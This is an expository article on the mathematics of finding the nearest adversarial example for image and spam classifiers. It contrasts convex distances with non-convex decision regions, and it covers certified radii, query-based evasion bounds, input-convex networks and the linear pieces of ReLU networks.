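# Why the nearest adversarial example is hard to find: convex distances and non-convex decision regions

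## The search for the nearest adversarial example as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that is close to another input but that a classifier labels differently. Most research on the subject concerns images. A neural network may label a photograph correctly, then give it another label when its pixel values are shifted by amounts that a person can hardly see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested networks trained on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and images from YouTube, and found such a change for every sample.

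The minimum adversarial distance is the distance from an input to the nearest input of another class, and researchers use it as a measure of robustness. Finding it is an optimisation problem in which one minimises the size of the change over all changes that flip the label. The main distinction in optimisation theory is between convex problems, which standard algorithms solve with a guarantee, and non-convex problems, which mostly come without one. In the search for the nearest adversarial example, the size of the change is a convex objective, but for most neural networks the condition that the label flips is non-convex.

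### Classifiers, regions and distances

A classifier with K classes computes K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for an input x and picks the class with the highest score. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps their order and so doesn't change the chosen class. All the inputs assigned to a class make up its decision region.

A two-pixel picture can show most of what follows. Let the pixel values x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let the score for the class "contrast" be |x₁ − x₂|, and let the score for the class "flat" always be 0.5. Then (0.6, 0.4) is classified as flat and (1, 0) as contrast. The decision region of "flat" is a diagonal band across the unit square, and the decision region of "contrast" is the two remaining corners.

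This classifier is already a small ReLU network. A ReLU is the function max(0, z), and a ReLU network alternates linear maps with layers of ReLUs. This one needs only two ReLUs, because |x₁ − x₂| = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The change to an input is a vector r with m coordinates, one per pixel value. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length √(r₁² + … + r_m²), and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.01, the ℓ1 distance is 7.84, the ℓ2 distance is 0.28 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01. If one pixel changes from black to white and the others don't change, all three distances are 1. None of these distances matches human judgement of similarity very well. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge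 this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but use such distances because earlier attacks and defences did.

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A filled square is convex, but a ring is not. The two-pixel classifier's flat region is convex, but its contrast region is not, because the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey in the flat region.

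A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, as with t². Every norm is convex, and the triangle inequality proves it in one line: for any λ between 0 and 1,

‖λr + (1 − λ)s‖ ≤ λ‖r‖ + (1 − λ)‖s‖.

Carlini and Wagner also attack under the ℓ0 distance, which counts the pixels that change. This distance is not convex, because the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each alter one pixel but their midpoint alters two. So ℓ0 is not a norm, and guarantees that require a convex distance do not apply to it.

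A point is feasible if it meets all the conditions of the problem. A local minimum is a feasible point better than all feasible points near it, and a global minimum is at least as good as every feasible point anywhere. The flat picture (0.6, 0.4) gives an example of both, if we look for the nearest contrast picture in ℓ2 distance and count a tie between the scores as contrast. The global minimum is (0.75, 0.25), at distance 0.212. The picture (0.25, 0.75), at distance 0.495, is only a local minimum. It is closer to the start than every contrast picture near it, but (0.75, 0.25), in the opposite corner, is much closer.

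### The 2013 formulation

Szegedy and colleagues write f(x) for the label of an image x with m pixel values (the label here, not a score) and l for the label that the search has to reach. Their problem is to minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to

1. f(x + r) = l
2. x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The second condition, the box, keeps every pixel within its legal range, so the result is still an image. If x already has the label l, the answer is r = 0. Otherwise there may be more than one shortest r, and any of them will do.

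They state without proof that exact computation is a hard problem in general; the proofs came later. Their own method replaces the first condition with a penalty on the network's loss, a number that shrinks as the network's output moves towards the label l. They write that this method would give the exact answer for convex losses, but gives an approximation because neural networks are non-convex in general.

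The paper's main table of digit experiments lists the average minimum distortion for six models, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. The values are 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 for the three linear classifiers, and 0.058, 0.065 and 0.086 for the three models with hidden layers. By the paper's second remark, only the linear classifiers' figures can count as true minima, because their loss is convex in the input. The search may have missed closer adversarial examples for the other three models.

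Both conditions treat pixel values as real numbers, although a stored image holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round the result. When the changes are very small, rounding can stop the example from being adversarial. They correct this by adjusting one pixel at a time, a step that never failed in their attacks. The continuous problem is therefore a reasonable approximation for images. The theory applies to continuous inputs such as pixel values but not to text, because convexity is defined using line segments between inputs, and the points between two words are not valid text.

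### Four versions of the problem

The 2013 problem names the label to reach. A search of this kind is targeted, and an untargeted search accepts any label other than the right one. A second choice concerns what to optimise. One can ask for the shortest change that flips the label, or fix a radius ε and ask for the change within it that does the most damage. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call these the min-radius form and the max-loss form. With y for the correct class and t for a target, the two choices give four problems, each with the box as a further condition:

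| | Shortest change | Largest loss within radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| Any other class | minimise ‖r‖ subject to max f_i(x + r) ≥ f_y(x + r), over i ≠ y | maximise max f_i(x + r) − f_y(x + r), over i ≠ y, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε |
| Class t | minimise ‖r‖ subject to f_t(x + r) ≥ max f_i(x + r), over i ≠ t | maximise f_t(x + r) − max f_i(x + r), over i ≠ t, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε |

The conditions use "≥" rather than ">" because a region without its boundary has no nearest point, only points that come ever closer to the edge. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also uses "≥", so that a tie counts as success.

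The right-hand column shows the margin loss, which is negative when the search has failed and positive when it has succeeded. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reverses the sign and minimises it. Many attacks instead maximise cross-entropy, the loss usually used to train networks. With more than two classes, the label doesn't flip at any single value of cross-entropy, so an attack that uses it has to check the label separately.

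An untargeted problem with K classes splits into K − 1 targeted problems, one for each wrong class, and the closest of their solutions solves the untargeted problem. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of doing this. Targets can also help an untargeted search. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use a target class only to steer the attack, and accept any wrong label it reaches along the way.

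Researchers fix the radius ε mostly because it gives a simple score for a whole network. This score, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that keep their correct label under every change of size at most ε. Scionis and colleagues object that the score depends heavily on ε. When they varied the radius in ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Minimum distances avoid the need to choose a radius, because one set of them gives the robust accuracy at every ε. If d*(x) is the minimum adversarial distance of a correctly labelled image x, the robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which d*(x) > ε.

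### From a fixed radius to the shortest change

For the other direction, let V(ε) be the largest margin loss within radius ε. A larger ball contains every smaller one around the same centre, so V never decreases as ε grows. It is negative for every radius below the minimum adversarial distance and at least zero from there on. For the flat picture (0.6, 0.4) in ℓ2 distance, V(ε) = √2·ε − 0.3 until the box constraint takes effect, which reaches zero at 0.212, the distance found above.

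Bisection locates the crossing by keeping two radii, a lower one at which V is negative and an upper one at which it is not. Each step tests the radius halfway between them, which becomes the new lower end if V is negative there and the new upper end otherwise. This halves the gap and requires knowing only whether V is negative at the tested radius, not its exact value.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran this procedure on a small digit-recognition network with Reluplex, a program that either returns an adversarial example within a given radius or proves that none exists. They start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound equal to the distance of an adversarial example found by an ordinary attack, and they stop once the gap is below 0.001. On the images where Reluplex finished, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042, and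 a search starting there takes six halvings. The attack's average ℓ1 distance over all the images was about 7.6, which takes thirteen. Each call to Reluplex is slow, so a first attack that finds a closer example saves time.

Bisection also works with attacks that cannot prove that no adversarial example exists, although the result then means less. When such an attack fails at some radius, there may be no adversarial example within it, or the attack may have missed one, so only the upper end of the search interval can be trusted. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) converted fixed-radius attacks into shortest-change attacks by searching over the radius, and the converted attacks lost surprisingly little performance. An attack scores 100% on their benchmark if it matches the best result of all the tested attacks on every image. That best result may be larger than the true minimum,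 which nobody had computed for those networks. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 distance, the converted APGD attack scored 92.9%, level with DDN, the leading attack built to find the shortest change.

### Upper and lower bounds

Any adversarial example, however it was found, gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, because if it is at distance d from the original image, the nearest one is at distance d or less. Anyone can check the bound by running the network once on the altered image and measuring its distance from the original.

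To prove that the minimum adversarial distance exceeds a lower bound ε, one must rule out every point in the ball of radius ε, and no finite number of failed attacks does that. A radius with such a proof is called a certified radius. Szegedy and colleagues already had the means to compute one. They bounded how much each layer can stretch a change in its input, and multiplied these bounds to get a constant L for the network. A change r in the input then moves the vector of scores by at most L‖r‖₂. The top two scores can move towards each other, so the gap between them can shrink, but by at most √2·L‖r‖₂. If the winning score leads the runner-up by m, the label therefore cannot change within a radius of m / (√2·L).

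The bound is valid but often far too conservative. For AlexNet, an image network with eight weight layers, Szegedy and colleagues report factors between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to about 790,000. If we ignore the network's normalisation layers, even a lead of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. The two-pixel classifier's layers have factors 2 and √2, and only one of its scores can move, so the certified radius for (0.6, 0.4) is 0.3 / (2√2) = 0.106, half the true distance. The bound is loose here because the product allows for both ReLUs being on at once, which never happens. As Szegedy and colleagues point out, small factors guarantee that no adversarial example is near, but large factors do not show that any exists.

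An attack only has to find one adversarial example, and it can use any search method because running the network on the result is enough to check it. A proof has to cover every point in the ball, and the practical way to do this is to replace the network with a simpler relaxation whose possible outputs include all of the network's. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, use an attack to find an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example and a relaxed problem to find a lower bound. Exact methods close the gap between the bounds but take longer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex (2017) takes a few hours to verify a single input to a network with 300 hidden units.

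### Which ingredients are convex

The objective ‖r‖ is convex for all three distances. The box, the ball of radius ε and their intersection are also convex, so only the condition on the classifier can make the problem non-convex. If the scores are linear functions of the input, each inequality f_t(x + r) ≥ f_i(x + r) defines a half-space, the target region is an intersection of half-spaces, and the targeted problem is convex. The untargeted problem may still be non-convex, because a union of convex regions need not be convex, but each of its K − 1 targeted parts is convex. With ReLUs, convexity is no longer guaranteed even for the targeted problem. Salman and colleagues trace the non-convexity of the feasible set to the activation functions. Carlini and Wagner call the condition on the classifier "highly non-linear" and rewrite it before optimising.

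The problem remains non-convex when the radius is fixed. The feasible set is then the intersection of a ball and a box, which is convex, but the classifier moves from the constraint into the objective. The search now has to maximise a margin loss that is in general not concave, and it can get stuck at a poor local maximum.

A ReLU network does not always make the problem hard either. The reverse of the two-pixel problem is to find the flat picture nearest to the contrast picture (0.9, 0.1). The network and the distance are the same, but the target is now the diagonal band, which is convex, and its nearest point, (0.75, 0.25), is the only local minimum.

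## What a convex distance guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

With the two-pixel classifier, a search for the nearest contrast picture can end in a poor local minimum, but a search for the nearest flat picture cannot. The searches differ because the flat region is convex and the contrast region is not. The convexity of the distance cannot explain the difference, since both searches use the same network and distance.

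### Why a local minimum is global in a convex problem

Let h be a convex function, let C be a convex set, and let x* be a local minimum of h over C. Suppose some point z in C has a smaller value, h(z) < h(x*). Consider the points x_λ = (1 − λ)x* + λz on the segment from x* to z, with λ between 0 and 1.

1. Every x_λ lies in C, because C is convex and contains both ends of the segment.
2. Every x_λ with λ > 0 has a smaller value than x*, because h(x_λ) ≤ (1 − λ)h(x*) + λh(z) < h(x*).
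3. As λ shrinks to 0, x_λ comes as close to x* as we like.

Feasible points arbitrarily close to x* would then have smaller values, so x* would not be a local minimum. Therefore no such z exists, and x* is a global minimum.

Only step 1 uses the convexity of the set, and that step fails for the flat picture (0.6, 0.4). Let x* = (0.25, 0.75) be the worse of the two local minima and z = (0.75, 0.25) the better one. The segment from x* to z leaves the target region immediately. For example, the picture (0.3, 0.7) lies a tenth of the way along it. Its distance from (0.6, 0.4) is 0.424, which is less than the 0.495 at x*, as step 2 predicts. But its pixels differ by only 0.4, so it is flat and therefore not feasible.

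A convex target region has no poor local minima, but some non-convex regions have none either. Suppose the starting region is a disc of radius 1, the input lies 0.1 from its centre, and the target is everything outside the disc. This target is not convex, but the distance from the input to the edge of the disc rises steadily from 0.9 on the near side to 1.1 on the far side, so the nearest point is the only local minimum.

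The theorem also allows more than one global minimum. If the condition is r₁ + r₂ ≥ 1, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and all the points between them are global minima in ℓ1 distance, each at distance 1. In ℓ2 distance, the nearest point of a closed convex set is always unique.

The proof also doesn't give a method for finding the minimum. An algorithm needs a usable description of the set C to do that. The standard methods need a way to test whether a point lies in C and, if it doesn't, to find a hyperplane that separates it from C. Without these, a convex problem can still be intractable.

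### A convex objective alone restricts nothing

We can rewrite any optimisation problem so that its objective is convex. Take "minimise h(x)" for any function h, however irregular, and add one variable t:

minimise t subject to h(x) ≤ t.

For each x, the smallest allowed t is h(x), so the two problems have the same minimum. The new objective, t, is linear and therefore convex, and any non-convexity in h is now in the constraint.

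For example, the function h(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.2x has two dips, one near x = −1 and a shallower one near x = 1. In the rewritten problem, the feasible points (x, t) are those on or above the graph of h, and we look for the lowest one. The bottom of the shallower dip is still a local minimum but not a global one. So we can't judge how hard the adversarial search is from the convexity of its objective alone.

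A second rewriting makes the feasible set S convex as well, by replacing it with its convex hull. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains S, and it consists of all weighted averages of points in S. The value of a linear function at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. A linear objective therefore has the same minimum over the hull as over S. Together, the two rewritings turn every minimisation problem that has a minimum into a convex one. Hard problems remain hard, because someone still has to describe the hull.

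The order of the two steps matters. Taking the convex hull of the two-pixel contrast region first and then minimising the distance over it would give 0, which is wrong. This happens because the hull contains the picture (0.6, 0.4), which lies on the segment between the two local minima. The distance is convex but not linear, so it can be lower at an average of several points than at any of those points.

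If we add t first, each contrast picture becomes a point in three dimensions, with its distance from (0.6, 0.4), or any larger number, as the third coordinate. The hull of these points also contains a point directly above (0.6, 0.4), which is a weighted average of the better local minimum (weight 0.7) and the worse one (weight 0.3). Its third coordinate is 0.7 × 0.212 + 0.3 × 0.495 = 0.297. No point in this hull has a third coordinate below 0.212, the true minimum.

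A hull that is easy to draw in two or three dimensions can have a very long description in many dimensions. The ℓ1 ball in D dimensions is the hull of 2D corners, but it has 2^D flat faces, and describing it by inequalities in the original coordinates takes one per face. For a 784-pixel digit, that means 1,568 corners and about 10^236 faces. With D extra variables t_i, the ball of radius C needs only 2D + 1 inequalities, −t_i ≤ r_i ≤ t_i for each i and t₁ + … + t_D ≤ C. Many hulls have no known short description of this kind, and for those, convex relaxations use a larger set that is simpler to describe.

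### The distance to a half-space

Linear classifiers are the simplest case in which the convex theory applies, and their minimum adversarial distances have a formula. Let the scores be f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i, and let y be the current class. Class i draws level with class y when

(w_i − w_y)·r ≥ f_y(x) − f_i(x).

The right-hand side is the current lead of y over i. Let w be the difference of the weight vectors and b > 0 the lead. We want the shortest change r such that w·r ≥ b.

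The answer uses the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*, which is the largest value of w·r over all changes r of length at most 1. It follows that w·r ≤ ‖w‖_*·‖r‖ for every r, so a change that satisfies the condition has length at least b / ‖w‖_*. A change of exactly this length in the best direction satisfies it. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals. For the condition 3r₁ + 4r₂ ≥ 5 the results are:

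| Distance | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Shortest change | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (3/5, 4/5) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (5/7, 5/7) | 5/7 |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, 5/4) | 5/4 |

In ℓ2 distance, the smallest change is proportional to the weight vector. In ℓ∞ distance, every coordinate moves by the same amount, since only the largest move affects the distance. In ℓ1 distance, the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight.

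With many pixels, the three distances differ widely. Suppose a linear classifier on 784 pixels has a lead of 5 and weights that all have size 0.1. The ℓ2 distance is 5/2.8 = 1.79, and the ℓ1 distance is 5/0.1 = 50. The ℓ∞ distance is only 5/78.4 = 0.064, because the small effects of all 784 pixels add up.

These figures ignore the box, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. No pixel can change by more than 1, so an ℓ1 distance of 50 requires changing at least fifty pixels. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, show how to include the box exactly for all three distances. For ℓ1, their algorithm sorts the pixels by the size of their weights, pushes the pixel with the largest weight to its limit, then the next, and stops when the condition holds. For ℓ∞, every pixel moves by the same amount in the direction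 that helps meet the condition, stopping if it reaches its limit. For ℓ2, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight, up to its limit.

Suppose the condition is again 3r₁ + 4r₂ ≥ 5 and the starting picture is black, (0, 0). The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ answers stay inside the box, but the ℓ1 answer would raise the second pixel by 5/4, which is more than the box allows. The algorithm instead raises the second pixel to 1, which contributes 4, and the first to 1/3, which contributes the remaining 1. This increases the distance from 5/4 to 4/3. For all three distances, the running time grows like D log D, where D is the number of pixels, which is about how long it takes to sort them.

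### One class, or any other class

For a linear classifier with K classes, the target region of a targeted search is an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, so it is convex. The dual-norm formula no longer gives the distance when several of the inequalities jointly determine it, but the distance can be found by solving a small convex program, which is linear for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and quadratic for ℓ2.

The target region of an untargeted search is a union of K − 1 half-spaces, which is usually not convex. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) states the untargeted problem with a single condition, that some class must have a higher probability than the correct one. It notes that this condition is not convex and concludes that the problem is non-trivial even for a linear model.

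The problem is not convex, and a local search can miss the nearest adversarial example. Suppose that one rival class at least ties with the original class when 3r₁ + 4r₂ ≥ 5, as before, and another does when −r₁ ≥ 2. The nearest point of the second half-space is (−2, 0), at ℓ2 distance 2. It is a local minimum because the first half-space contains no points near it. The global minimum is (3/5, 4/5), at distance 1.

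But the problem is still easy to solve by finding the distance to each half-space and taking the smallest. Without the box, that takes K − 1 divisions. With the box, Hein and Andriushchenko solve one convex problem for each rival class and keep the smallest change, which is the exact minimum for a linear classifier. Their algorithm solves a non-convex problem exactly, so non-convexity alone doesn't make a problem intractable, although they describe the general problem as typically "non-convex and thus intractable". This one is tractable because the union has only K − 1 convex pieces, which anyone with the weights can list.

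Tabacof and Valle also considered trying every label, but rejected it as "too costly" for ImageNet and drew their target labels at random instead. This is a fair objection for their deep network, because each target label needs its own run of bisection, with up to 150 iterations of a local optimiser at every step. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes and the 146,523 inputs of their ImageNet network, trying every label would take 999 sorts of 146,523 numbers. That is about 2.5 billion elementary steps, which an ordinary computer finishes quickly.

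We can also describe the untargeted problem for a linear classifier as finding the nearest point outside a convex set. This set is the starting region, where class y scores higher than every other class, and it is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. The search is easy here because the set has at most K − 1 faces.

### When one of the two regions is convex

Researchers working on spam filters studied the same problem before the term "adversarial example" existed. A spammer wants to get a message past the filter while changing it as little as possible. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied this problem for a spammer who doesn't know the filter's weights and can only send messages and see whether they pass. Earlier work had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek measured changes with a weighted ℓ1 distance, in which a unit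 of change can count more for some features than for others.

They gave an efficient method for reconstructing the boundary of a linear filter. It finds points where the label flips on the way from the spam message to an ordinary one, then estimates the weights with one line search per feature. Once the attacker knows the weights, the formula for half-spaces gives the smallest change that flips the label.

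*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the question to all two-class classifiers in which at least one class has a convex decision region. This family includes linear classifiers, anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, and many quadratic classifiers. The number of queries needed to reconstruct a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features D. Nelson and colleagues avoid this by searching directly for a small change, leaving most of the boundary unknown. Their attacker only needs a change at most 1 + ε times as large as the minimum.

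The two cases of the family are very different problems. If the target region is convex, the search minimises a convex function over a convex set, so the theorem about local minima applies. If the starting region is convex instead, the search minimises the same function over the outside of a convex set. Nelson and colleagues call this generally hard, but they solve it with few queries in ℓ1 distance.

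#### The ℓ1 search from a convex starting region

The method bisects on the radius C. Each step tests the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(lower × upper), rather than the midpoint, because the goal is relative accuracy. Each test makes at most 2D queries, one at each corner of the ℓ1 ball of radius C around the original input. At each corner, only one feature differs from the original, by C in either direction.

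If all 2D corners of the ball (two for each of the D dimensions) have the original label, then so does the whole ball. Every point of the ball is a weighted average of corners, and a convex region that contains the corners contains all their averages. C is then a new lower bound. If some corner has the other label, that corner is an adversarial example at distance C, so C is a new upper bound.

The two-pixel classifier fits this case because its flat region is convex. For the starting point (0.6, 0.4) and C = 0.2, the four corners to test are (0.8, 0.4), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2). Their pixels differ by at most 0.4, so all four are flat and, by convexity, no contrast picture lies within ℓ1 distance 0.2. At C = 0.4, the corner (1, 0.4) is a contrast picture. Further steps converge on the true ℓ1 distance, 0.3. The second contrast region, in the opposite corner of the square, does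 not affect the result because the queries cover every relevant direction.

The number of rounds is small. If the first upper bound is 1,000 times the first lower bound and the attacker wants an answer within 1%, ten rounds are enough. With 784 features, that makes at most 15,680 queries. The attacker can avoid some of these by dropping every direction whose corner kept its label at a radius that turned out to be an upper bound, because convexity rules out an adversarial example closer in along that direction. A refined version of the method needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, where L is the number of rounds. In the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L.

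The example the method finds always differs from the original in a single feature. This may be acceptable for spam with unbounded features, but image pixels must stay inside a box, which causes a problem here as it did for the half-space. When C is larger than the amount a pixel can change before reaching its limit, the corresponding corner of the ball lies outside the box. The part of the ball inside the box then has other corners, possibly far more than 2D of them. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can query any point in the feature space, though they acknowledge that a real attacker can only send legitimate objects such as emails.

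#### Why ℓ2 distance needs so many queries

The same approach fails for ℓ2 distance because an ℓ2 ball is not the convex hull of a few points. When queried points keep the starting label, the attacker learns only that the starting region contains their hull. With D features, if the attacker queries the 2D points at distance 1 along the axes, the largest ℓ2 ball inside their hull has radius 1/√D. For 784 features that radius is 1/28, so the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of 28. For ℓ∞ distance the factor is D, which is 784 here.

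Nelson and colleagues prove that no cleverer choice of queries helps much in the worst case. Their argument compares two classifiers that give the same answers to all of the attacker's queries. The first classifier's starting region is a ball of radius R around the original input, so its minimum adversarial distance is R. The second's starting region is only the convex hull of the queries that kept the original label. If the queries leave a gap in some direction, the boundary of this hull is less than R from the original input.

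To make sure that the answer is right to within a factor of 1 + ε for both classifiers, the attacker must leave no large gap. Every direction must lie within an angle φ of some query, where cos φ = 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1 that angle is about 25 degrees. In two dimensions a handful of queries would cover all directions. In D dimensions it takes at least (1/sin φ)^(D−2) of them, which works out as

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

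For ε = 0.1 and D = 100, α is 5.76 and the bound is about 10^37 queries. For a digit with 784 pixels, even an answer within a factor of two (ε = 1) takes at least 7 × 10^48 queries. The bound becomes trivial only when the allowed factor reaches about √D, where the 2D axis queries are already enough.

A similar argument for ℓ∞ distance uses the corners of a cube instead of directions on a sphere. For ε = 0.1 and D = 100, it gives about 7 × 10^16 queries. The argument holds only for ε below 1, and Nelson and colleagues leave open what happens between a factor of 2 and a factor of D.

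#### What the bound counts

The ℓ2 result bounds the number of queries needed by an attacker who sees only labels. It does not bound computation, and it does not apply to an attacker who has the model. In the proof, the classifier's starting region is a ball around the original input, so anyone who can read its formula knows that the distance is R. An attacker who sees only labels needs 10^37 queries to rule out a dent in the ball. The bound holds however much computing power the attacker has, and it doesn't depend on an open question such as whether P equals NP.

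When the model is known, the difficulty of computing the exact distance depends on how the convex starting region is described. If the region is an intersection of a few thousand half-spaces, a few thousand divisions give the exact distance, just as for a linear classifier. If it is an ellipsoid with a known equation, an exact method exists for ℓ2 distance. The hard case is a region that, like the ℓ1 ball, has a short description but too many faces to list.

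Label-only access also makes the search harder when the target region is convex. If the attacker knows the region, an ordinary convex solver finds the nearest point. If the attacker can only ask for labels, querying the corners of a ball around the original input is not enough to determine whether the ball meets the target region, because the two may touch somewhere other than at a corner.

Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method instead. It collects sample points by taking a random walk inside the target region from a known starting point. It then cuts the region through the average of the samples and keeps the side that faces the ball. Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. After enough cuts, either a sample has landed in the ball or the region and the ball very probably don't intersect.

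| Distance | Convex target region | Convex starting region |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | about D⁵ queries for each search | at most 2D queries per round |
| ℓ2 | about D⁵ queries for each search | exponentially many in D, for any fixed ε |
| ℓ∞ | about D⁵ queries for each search | exponentially many in D, for ε below 1 |

The D⁵ entries leave out constants and logarithms. For 784 features, D⁵ is about 3 × 10^14, which is polynomial but not practical. So when only labels are available and distance is measured in ℓ1, the non-convex problem needs far fewer queries than the convex one.

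### Networks that are convex in their input

A neural network can also be designed to have one convex region. An input-convex network computes a score g(x) that is a convex function of the input. Its first layer may use any weights. Each later layer must use nonnegative weights on the previous layer's ReLU outputs, but it may also take the original input directly, with weights of either sign.

These rules keep the score convex because each layer preserves convexity. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and it stays convex when a linear function of the input is added. Applying the ReLU preserves convexity because the ReLU is convex and non-decreasing. The proof fails if a weight is negative, since multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave.

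Suppose a network assigns class A when g(x) > 0 and class B otherwise. If g is convex, the region of class B is convex too. The two-pixel classifier is an example, with g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, where A means contrast and B means flat. Its g is convex because both ReLUs enter the score with a positive weight of 1.

A search from A to B has a convex target region. For a ReLU network, the search can be written as a linear or quadratic program by replacing each equation z = max(0, a), where a is the input of a ReLU and z its output, with the two inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. These allow z to be larger than the true output, but a larger z can only raise the score, because all the later weights on it are non-negative. The program requires this score to be at most 0, so the true score is also at most 0, and every input that satisfies the constraints belongs to class B.

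The replacement is exact for the search from A to B but useless for the search from B to A, even though the network and the distance are the same. The search from B to A has to raise the score, and the program could do that by increasing z without changing the input.

Convexity also gives a quick certified radius for inputs of class A. The graph of a convex function never goes below its tangent planes, so

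g(x + r) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·r ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖_*·‖r‖,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes of g at x. The label therefore cannot change within a radius of g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_*. To compute it, one runs the network once forwards and once backwards.

For the contrast picture (0.9, 0.1), the score is 0.3 and the gradient is (1, −1), so the certified radius in ℓ2 distance is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212. This is exactly the distance to the nearest flat picture. Multiplying the layer factors gives a bound half as large, 0.106.

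The tangent bound can underestimate the distance to the boundary. For example, the one-dimensional score g(x) = x + 4·max(0, x − 1) has value 6 and slope 5 at x = 2, so the certified radius is 6/5 = 1.2. But the score doesn't reach 0 until x = 0, at distance 2, because the slope drops from 5 to 1 below x = 1. The convex program finds the exact distance but takes more computation.

A design of this kind protects one class better than the other, which suits problems where attackers want to change the label in only one direction. A spammer, for example, only wants blocked messages to pass. If "blocked" is class A, every blocked message has a certified radius, and finding the exact distance to the nearest message that would pass is a convex problem. The design is less useful with more than two classes, because even if every score is convex, whether one score exceeds another depends on their difference,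 which need not be convex.

Input convexity restricts what the network can learn. A convex region that contains two images also contains every weighted average of them, so an input-convex network cannot classify all its training images correctly if an image of class A is a weighted average of images of class B. A feature-convex classifier loosens this restriction by applying a fixed transformation to the input before the convex part. The region of class B is then convex in the transformed features but need not be convex in the pixels, so the exact search may lose its guarantee. A weaker certified radius is still available. If the transformation stretches distances by at most a factor s, one computes the radius in the features and divides it by s.

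Ordinary training does not constrain the signs of the weights. The resulting scores mix convex and concave parts, and in general neither the starting region nor the target region is convex.

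## How a network's decision region breaks into convex pieces

Each decision region of a ReLU network consists of finitely many convex pieces, and finding the nearest point in a single piece is a convex problem. An exact search can solve one such problem per piece and keep the closest point, just as the untargeted search for a linear classifier does. A linear classifier with K classes has only K − 1 pieces to check, but a small neural network can have too many for any computer to list.

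### One activation pattern, one linear function

At a given input, each ReLU is either on, passing its positive input through unchanged, or off, outputting 0. The activation pattern is the list of these states. The two-pixel classifier has two ReLUs, with inputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. If the first pixel is brighter, only the first ReLU is on and the contrast score is x₁ − x₂. If the second pixel is brighter, only the second ReLU is on and the score is x₂ − x₁. The score is therefore linear on each half of the square.

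The same holds for a network of any depth. Fix an activation pattern and follow the calculation layer by layer:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If the unit is on, this sum must be at least 0, and if it is off, at most 0. Either condition defines a half-space.
2. With its state fixed, the unit outputs either that sum or 0. Both are linear functions of the network's input.
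3. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of linear functions, which is linear again. Its state adds one more half-space, and its output is also linear.
4. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the scores are linear functions of the input.
5. Class t wins if its score is at least as high as each of the others, which adds K − 1 half-spaces.

An intersection of finitely many half-spaces is a convex polyhedron, so the inputs that share a pattern and a class form a convex piece. The decision region of class t is the union of its pieces over all patterns. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives explicit formulas for the half-spaces. Computing them at a given input takes little more work than running the network once.

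Finding the nearest point in one piece means solving a linear or quadratic program, as in the targeted search for a linear classifier. For a digit classifier with 60 hidden units and ten classes, the program has 69 inequalities from the network and two per pixel from the box. An ordinary solver handles this easily.

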